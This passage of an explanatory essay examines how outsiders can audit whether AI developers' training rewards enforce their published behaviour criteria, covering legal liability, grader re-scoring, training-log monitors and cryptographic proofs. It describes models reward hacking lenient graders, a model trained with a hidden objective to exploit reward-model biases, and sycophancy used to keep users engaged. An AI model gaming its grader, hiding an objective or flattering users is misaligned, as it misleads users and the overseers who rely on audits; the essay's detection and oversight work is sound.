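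### When a public statement becomes deceptive

A developer's public statements can also make it liable under consumer protection law. In the United States, a statement is generally deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this rule nationally, doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

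The wording of a criterion makes a legal difference. "Our models do not flatter users" is false if they regularly do, whereas "We aim to train models that do not flatter users" is false only if the company isn't really trying, which outsiders can rarely show without internal records. The second statement could still mislead people if the company's publicity suggested that it had already succeeded. The warnings that OpenAI and Anthropic attach to their documents therefore reduce legal risk as well as false assurance.

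On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims about products that were in fact harmful. The states allege that OpenAI kept up a façade of safety, with examples including its largely abandoned nonprofit status, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, and the age rating of its app. They also cite sycophancy in some of its models as evidence that it manipulated users to keep them engaged.

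The pledge about computing power exposes the company to a lawsuit because it is specific enough to check. A promise to "take safety seriously" would have carried much less legal risk, but it would also have given the public much less information.

The FTC's own inquiry is at an earlier stage. On the same day, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena used to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify. An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News and said they concerned possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

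Neither outlet reported that the demands cover reward criteria or behavior specifications, and a subpoena isn't a finding of wrongdoing. The inquiry is relevant because investigators who have both marketing materials and internal records can compare what a company told the public with what it did. They could also compare a specification with the reward that was supposed to implement it.

Legal risk could also make published criteria more informative, but only if it discourages publication more among developers who don't enforce their rules than among those who do. It might discourage both equally. If both groups in the earlier invented example published half as often, seeing that a developer had published criteria would still raise the estimated chance that it complies to only 54%, and the public would have fewer rules to work with. Developers can also respond by writing vaguer rules, a risk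 Chan also saw in adherence reporting.

### Whether fixing visible problems hastens deployment

Lawsuits and subpoenas push developers to fix faults that other people can see. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, argued in November 2025 that fixing visible faults could make the most serious risks worse. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or allow others to, until such a problem is solved. Illegible problems are obscure or hard to understand, so leaders may well deploy a system without solving them. Solving a legible problem therefore removes an obstacle to deployment while the illegible problems remain. Dai concludes that working on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe.

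Suppose leaders will deploy a powerful system as soon as all the problems they can see look solved. The visible problems will take six years to solve and the hidden ones eight, so deployment comes two years too early. If extra effort on the visible problems gets them solved in four years, deployment comes four years too early.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that leaders will wait to deploy until the visible problems are solved. If competition makes them deploy in year five regardless, solving the visible problems by year four leaves only the hidden ones at deployment, and the extra effort was clearly worthwhile. Recent practice gives some reason to doubt that leaders wait. OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update even though some of its testers had said that something was off. Vague unease, however, is not the kind of obvious problem Dai has in mind. Solving visible problems can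 also help with hidden ones. For example, a better method for finding a grader's errors might reveal errors nobody had thought to look for.

Dai's mechanism doesn't require anyone to hold a false belief about the problems they can see. One commenter who largely agreed with *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* was not very worried that progress on legible problems would give people unfounded confidence. Another commenter thought the most important illegible problem might be that leaders don't realize they shouldn't judge safety only by the problems they can see. This is close to the worry that auditors will treat a rubric as a complete list of what could go wrong.

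A problem can be covered by a written criterion and still not be legible in Dai's sense. Sycophancy was in the Model Spec, and OpenAI staff had discussed it, but no figure for it reached the people who decided on the launch. It began to affect launch decisions only when OpenAI made it a test that could block a release. Publishing a rule and measuring breaches of it can therefore bring a hidden problem to leaders' attention, and Dai's argument gives no reason to object to that. The argument applies more to a developer that releases its model as soon as the model meets, say, 95% of a fixed list of criteria. Each improvement on those criteria would bring the release closer, even if the model was getting worse in ways the list didn't cover.

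## What auditors need to see besides the text

Besides its written criteria, a developer can give auditors the grader's identity, the grading prompts and weights, and its training logs. Each of these provides only partial information about the enforced standard.

| What the developer provides | What an auditor can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's name and version | Whether the grader changed during training, and how it judges test replies if outsiders can run it | Whether the developer modified it |
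| Grading prompts | Exceptions and instructions that the rubric leaves out | Whether the grader follows them |
| Weights | Which criterion wins when two conflict | How much the rubric counts against other reward terms |
| Other reward terms | How often they reverse the rubric's choice | What an unreadable term responds to |
| Human-labeled test set | The grader's error rate on each criterion | Its error rate on replies unlike those in the set |
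| Training logs | What training rewarded at each stage | Behavior on prompts outside training |
| Final model | How often it breaks a rule | Why it does |

The grading model's name and version number are easy to disclose. They matter because a new version can be much stricter or more lenient than the old one, as Sunkavalli found with essay graders. Human-labeled test sets take more work to provide, and they are most useful if the replies come from late in training and the developer didn't use them to tune its grading prompts.

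Auditors can count how often a learned reward model overrides the written rubric without knowing why the model gave the scores it did. Suppose a log contains 10,000 pairs of replies to the same prompt in which one reply scores clearly higher on the rubric. If the other reply gets the higher total reward in 3,000 of those pairs, the learned model overrides the rubric in 30% of these clear cases, and a better grader wouldn't change that.

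If a developer won't release records, an auditor can still send it written questions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. The reliability of such answers depends on the company's honesty, but giving a specific false answer is riskier for a company than issuing a vague document.

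### Re-scoring logged replies

The most direct test of enforcement is to grade the model's training replies again. The reference panel in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* provides a method that an auditor could adapt:

1. Draw replies at random from early, middle and late training. The auditor should do this, because a developer could pick flattering ones.
2. Give several stronger graders the same rubric and grading prompt that the training grader had, so that only the grader differs.
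3. Compare the verdicts on each criterion, especially where the training grader gave credit.
4. Ask human experts to check some verdicts on which the graders agree, as well as some on which they disagree.

The auditor should decide in advance what counts as a rejected credit. An auditor who requires every panel member to reject a credit, as Mahmoud and colleagues did during training, finds fewer errors than one who uses a majority vote.

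Their rubrics averaged about 26 criteria per prompt, so re-scoring replies to 300 prompts with three graders requires about 23,000 verdicts for each stage of training. A grader can cover a whole rubric in one call, so a large developer can afford this, but it is still expensive for most outsiders.

The human check matters because graders share mistakes. In an invented example, an auditor samples 1,000 credits for "the refusal is not judgmental". The panel rejects 100 of them and accepts 900. Experts read all the rejected credits and find that 80 were undeserved. They also read 100 of the accepted ones and find 5 undeserved, which implies about 45 among the 900. By this estimate, the error rate is (80 + 45) / 1,000, or 12.5%, and the panel missed more than a third of the errors. The estimate is rough, since 5 errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with about 15 to 100 errors among the 900.

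Because re-scoring can't show that a rubric is incomplete, the experts should also compare some replies without using it.

### A diagnostic that needs no second grader

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check, the self-internalization gap, that uses only the model in training. They reason that a model that has learned to follow a rubric should write much the same replies whether or not it can see the rubric.

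At each stage, they put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write 10 replies to each of 300 prompts. The same model then calculates how probable each of those replies is with the rubric in view and without it. The gap is

(average log-probability per token without the rubric) − (average log-probability per token with the rubric)

A token is a short piece of text, and its log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to writing it next. If the average log-probability is −0.60 with the rubric and −0.85 without it, the gap is −0.25. A gap closer to zero means the rubric makes less difference to what the model writes.

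In each of the four main training runs, the gap correlated with the reference panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both rise and then flatten will often correlate highly, so the timing of their peaks is stronger evidence. With the weak grader, the gap and the panel's score both stopped improving partway through training, while the training grader's score kept rising until the end or close to it. In every run, the gap and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other. That is close enough to warn a developer that something is wrong, but it isn't precise, since 100 steps is more than a fifth of the medical run.

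An auditor would need the rubrics and saved copies of the model from several stages of training, or a developer willing to run the calculation. The result would not identify which criterion had failed, and it depends on how the model interprets the rubric. For example, a model that takes "acknowledges the user's feelings" to mean a stock phrase could close the gap by always writing that phrase.

Auditors also cannot use the gap to detect an incomplete rubric. With the strong grader, the gap kept improving until the end of the medical run, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's replies on most prompts.

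### Finding a new habit in the logs

Training logs can reveal a shortcut that no criterion mentions. Wang and colleagues tested this with CHERRL, their environment for planting a known bias in the reward. They built an AI agent that could see the training step, prompt, reply, total score and rubric, but not how much of the score came from the planted bonus.

The agent compares early replies with late ones, guesses what has changed, and counts how often the new feature appears. It then narrows down when the feature began to spread and examines replies with high scores. If none of its guesses passes these checks, it raises no alarm.

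The researchers could see both the bonus and the rubric score, so they knew roughly at which step each shortcut had taken hold. The table compares that reference step with three detectors' estimates. Claude Code is a general coding agent, run here on Anthropic's Opus model. The fixed monitor read the replies from each step in isolation.

| Run | Reference step | CHERRL's agent | Claude Code | Fixed monitor |
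|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 470 | 332 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| Medicine, certain words | 91 | 86 | 110 | Missed |
| Medicine, tone | 68 | 75 | 90 | Missed |
| Medicine, self-praise | 460 | 454 | 450 | Missed |

CHERRL's agent came within 16 steps of the reference start in five runs. It was 82 steps late in the format run, but that habit spread slowly, and other reasonable definitions put its start as late as step 443. The fixed monitor missed all three medical runs, and so did a second version that could also see the scores. A friendly closing line in a medical answer looks suspicious only when almost every reply has one and earlier replies didn't.

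Claude Code also detected the problem in all six runs, so the special agent's advantage was in identifying when the problem began. Auditors could therefore use an ordinary coding agent to check whether something had changed, then re-score the replies from around the time of the change.

Each of these runs contained one planted bias, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a run with no bias, or whether it could separate several weak biases. Training is supposed to change replies, so an auditor also has to decide whether a new habit is bad. A log can show that apologies became more common, but not whether they should have.

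### An auditing game with a hidden objective

Anthropic tested the value of access more directly in 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models. The model learned about these biases from invented documents. One supposed bias was that reward models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and the trained model added chocolate where it didn't belong.

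Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its training data and its weights (the numbers inside the neural network), and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read replies, and did not find it.

This result is only weak evidence for giving auditors deeper access, because it rests on one team's failure. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. The data also included documents that described the biases in plain words, which a team could find by searching for the right terms. No such document would exist for a real grader that is lenient about preachy endings. In an ordinary audit, the nearest equivalent would be the grader's logged verdicts, which an auditor has to analyze statistically.

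### What internal access showed METR

METR's recent work at Anthropic was about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, not how Anthropic rewards its models. It is still a good example of what an auditor can learn from the records behind a public document.

Anthropic stated in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR also read a private version, which was less certain. The private version's central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than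 "less than two".

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at that point. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that Anthropic would meet the threshold if it observed or expected progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI was a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

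The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but understated how close the company might be to the threshold, and a reader of the public report could not have known this. Auditors of reward criteria should expect similar cases, in which a published sentence is defensible but the internal evidence is much less reassuring.

Anthropic gave METR extensive access. METR's list of what it received, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes metrics on reinforcement learning, benchmark scores for internal models and interviews with staff. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

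METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives readers its main conclusions but reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR said readers therefore have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Private access can correct an auditor's own false assurance, but everyone else still has to trust the auditor.

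An earlier case shows why auditors should judge a claim separately from the evidence offered for it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. For example, the report had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. An auditor of reward criteria might likewise find that a model rarely gives judgmental refusals but that the rubric its developer cites is poor evidence for this.

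Some outside reviews involve less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. They disclosed both facts at the top of the review. Anthropic made no redactions, but a reader who saw only the words "independent review" could easily have assumed that the reviewers had examined the underlying data.

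### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this disclosure, though mostly to regulators. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. Under Annex XI of the Act, this documentation must include the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, "what the model is designed to optimise for", and the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable.

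For a model trained on rubrics, a natural reading of that phrase would include the criteria, the weights and the other reward terms. But the Act doesn't specify how detailed the answer must be, so a developer might hand over its complete reward formula or just write that it optimizes for helpful and harmless replies.

These duties under the Act began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them with fines began a year later. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also request access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Those experts could run the checks described above, which the public has no right to do.

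The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers intended behavior in more detail. It is voluntary, and developers can use it to show they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers that sign it promise to tell the AI Office which principles a model should follow, how it should prioritize principles and instructions, and which topics it should refuse to discuss. They also promise to provide the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation.

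The Code calls for a behavior specification, and Annex XI calls for the optimization target. Neither explicitly requires a developer to report how accurately its grader applied the written criteria. A regulator could still ask, and the answer would be more informative than the specification or the target.

### Proving which criteria the developer used

A developer that appears to disclose everything might still show the auditor a tidy rubric and a strong grader after training the model with different ones. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017), a law review article about automated decisions such as visa lotteries, addresses this kind of problem by combining two tools from cryptography.

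The first is a commitment. Before training, the developer runs its criteria, weights, grading prompts and grader through a function that turns them into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can work out the files from the string, especially if the developer mixes in a secret random number. Changing even a comma in the rubric would produce a different string, so an auditor who later receives the files can quickly check whether they match the published one.

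A matching string proves that the developer hasn't altered the files since publishing the string, but not that the developer used them in training. A developer could also publish several strings and later reveal only the most flattering set of files. Auditors should therefore insist on one public commitment per training run, with a dated addition whenever the criteria change.

Kroll and colleagues use zero-knowledge proofs to link the files to their use. These let a company prove that a decision followed from the committed rule without revealing the rule. For years, such proofs were far too slow for large language models, but that has started to change. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a particular reply came from it.

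Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Producing proofs requires roughly 72 times as much computing as serving the same model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

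Anthropic built FlashProve for people who use or evaluate a finished model. The same method could prove that a committed grader gave a logged verdict, since the verdict is also a language model's reply. Proving millions of verdicts would take more computing than any developer would spend, but an auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample. Suppose the developer commits to its whole log, and 1% of the verdicts didn't come from the grader it named. If the auditor picks 300 verdicts at random, the chance of picking at least one of those is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. With a grader like Llama 4 Maverick and 1,024 tokens per request, producing the 300 proofs would take about 47 minutes on one high-end chip, and checking them would take about 85 minutes.

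This would establish which grader judged which reply, but not whether those verdicts affected the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes ways to check that the training a developer recorded is what produced its model. For example, an auditor could start from a saved copy of the model, repeat a short stretch of training and compare the result with the next saved copy. To do this for reinforcement learning, the auditor would need the logged replies and rewards as well as the model.

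FlashProve also has a gap between text and practice. Its team has published a paper, a formal version of the protocol and the code that runs, but doesn't promise that they match, so somebody has to compare them by hand. No proof of this kind can show that a verdict was correct, so a lenient grader that accepts preachy refusals would still pass.

### Objections to deeper access

Developers' main objection is confidentiality. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety-relevant information, including details of training, could help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gives selected evaluators deep access and has them publish their reasoned conclusions. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's assessment on similar grounds but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check.

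This is a fair reason not to publish everything, since a full reward formula could help a competitor. But the grader's error rate on judgmental language would help a competitor very little, and it may be the most useful number in the audit for an outsider. Developers could publish error rates by criterion and share the prompts and weights only with auditors.

It also matters who controls the redactions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's November reports. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that under a newer agreement, Anthropic can't veto METR's publications and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

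The amount of work involved is a more serious obstacle for most auditors. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR needed about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks to answer one question about one company. An audit of a single criterion could be much smaller. With access to the developer's logs, an auditor needs little more than a spreadsheet to count how often the total reward overrides the rubric. Expert labels are the expensive part, so auditors should use them for the criteria where a mistake would do the most harm.

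People may also game the criteria once they know them. Publishing the criteria makes little difference to a model in training, because it adapts to the grader either way. The danger is greater for the audit, because a developer that knows the test prompts can train on them, and later models may learn about published tests from their training data. Auditors can avoid much of this by publishing their methods but keeping the prompts secret, and by choosing their samples after training ends.

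Mistakes that all graders share are the hardest problem. Mahmoud and colleagues don't rule out that their panel had the same blind spots as the graders it was checking. Their weak and strong graders also made similar mistakes, which they take as a sign that rubric grading in general has limits. Human labels help, as in the example of the 1,000 credits, but only if people agree on what the criterion means. If experts split evenly on whether a refusal is judgmental, the grader has no meaningful error rate on that reply, and the audit should report the experts' disagreement instead.

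### A limited audit statement

An audit statement can prevent some false assurance by being exact about its scope, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is. It says its conclusions cover Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not Claude Mythos Preview, and it gives the date of the version of Anthropic's report that METR first reviewed. A statement about a reward criterion could do the same. The one below is invented and uses the error rate from the re-scoring example.

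> Between November 2 and 20, 2026, the auditors examined whether the training of Model A, version 2.3, discouraged judgmental refusals. The developer provided its rubrics, grading prompts, weights and training logs, and the auditors chose their own samples. In the last tenth of training, about 12.5% of the credits that the grader gave for non-judgmental refusals were undeserved (plausible range 9% to 19%). When the criterion against judgmental refusals favored one of two replies, the total reward favored the same reply in 88% of pairs. The auditors cannot explain why it did not in the other 12%, because the developer did not provide the training data for its learned reward model. The finished model gave judgmental refusals to 20 of 500 test prompts, or 4% (range 2% to 6%). The evidence supports the claim that training discouraged judgmental refusals on prompts like those tested. It does not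 cover other criteria, long conversations, languages other than English or later versions of the model. The developer could not veto this statement and redacted nothing from it.

With only the rubric and the finished model, the auditors could have reported the 4% figure and compared it with the developer's rule. They would have had to leave out the claim about training.
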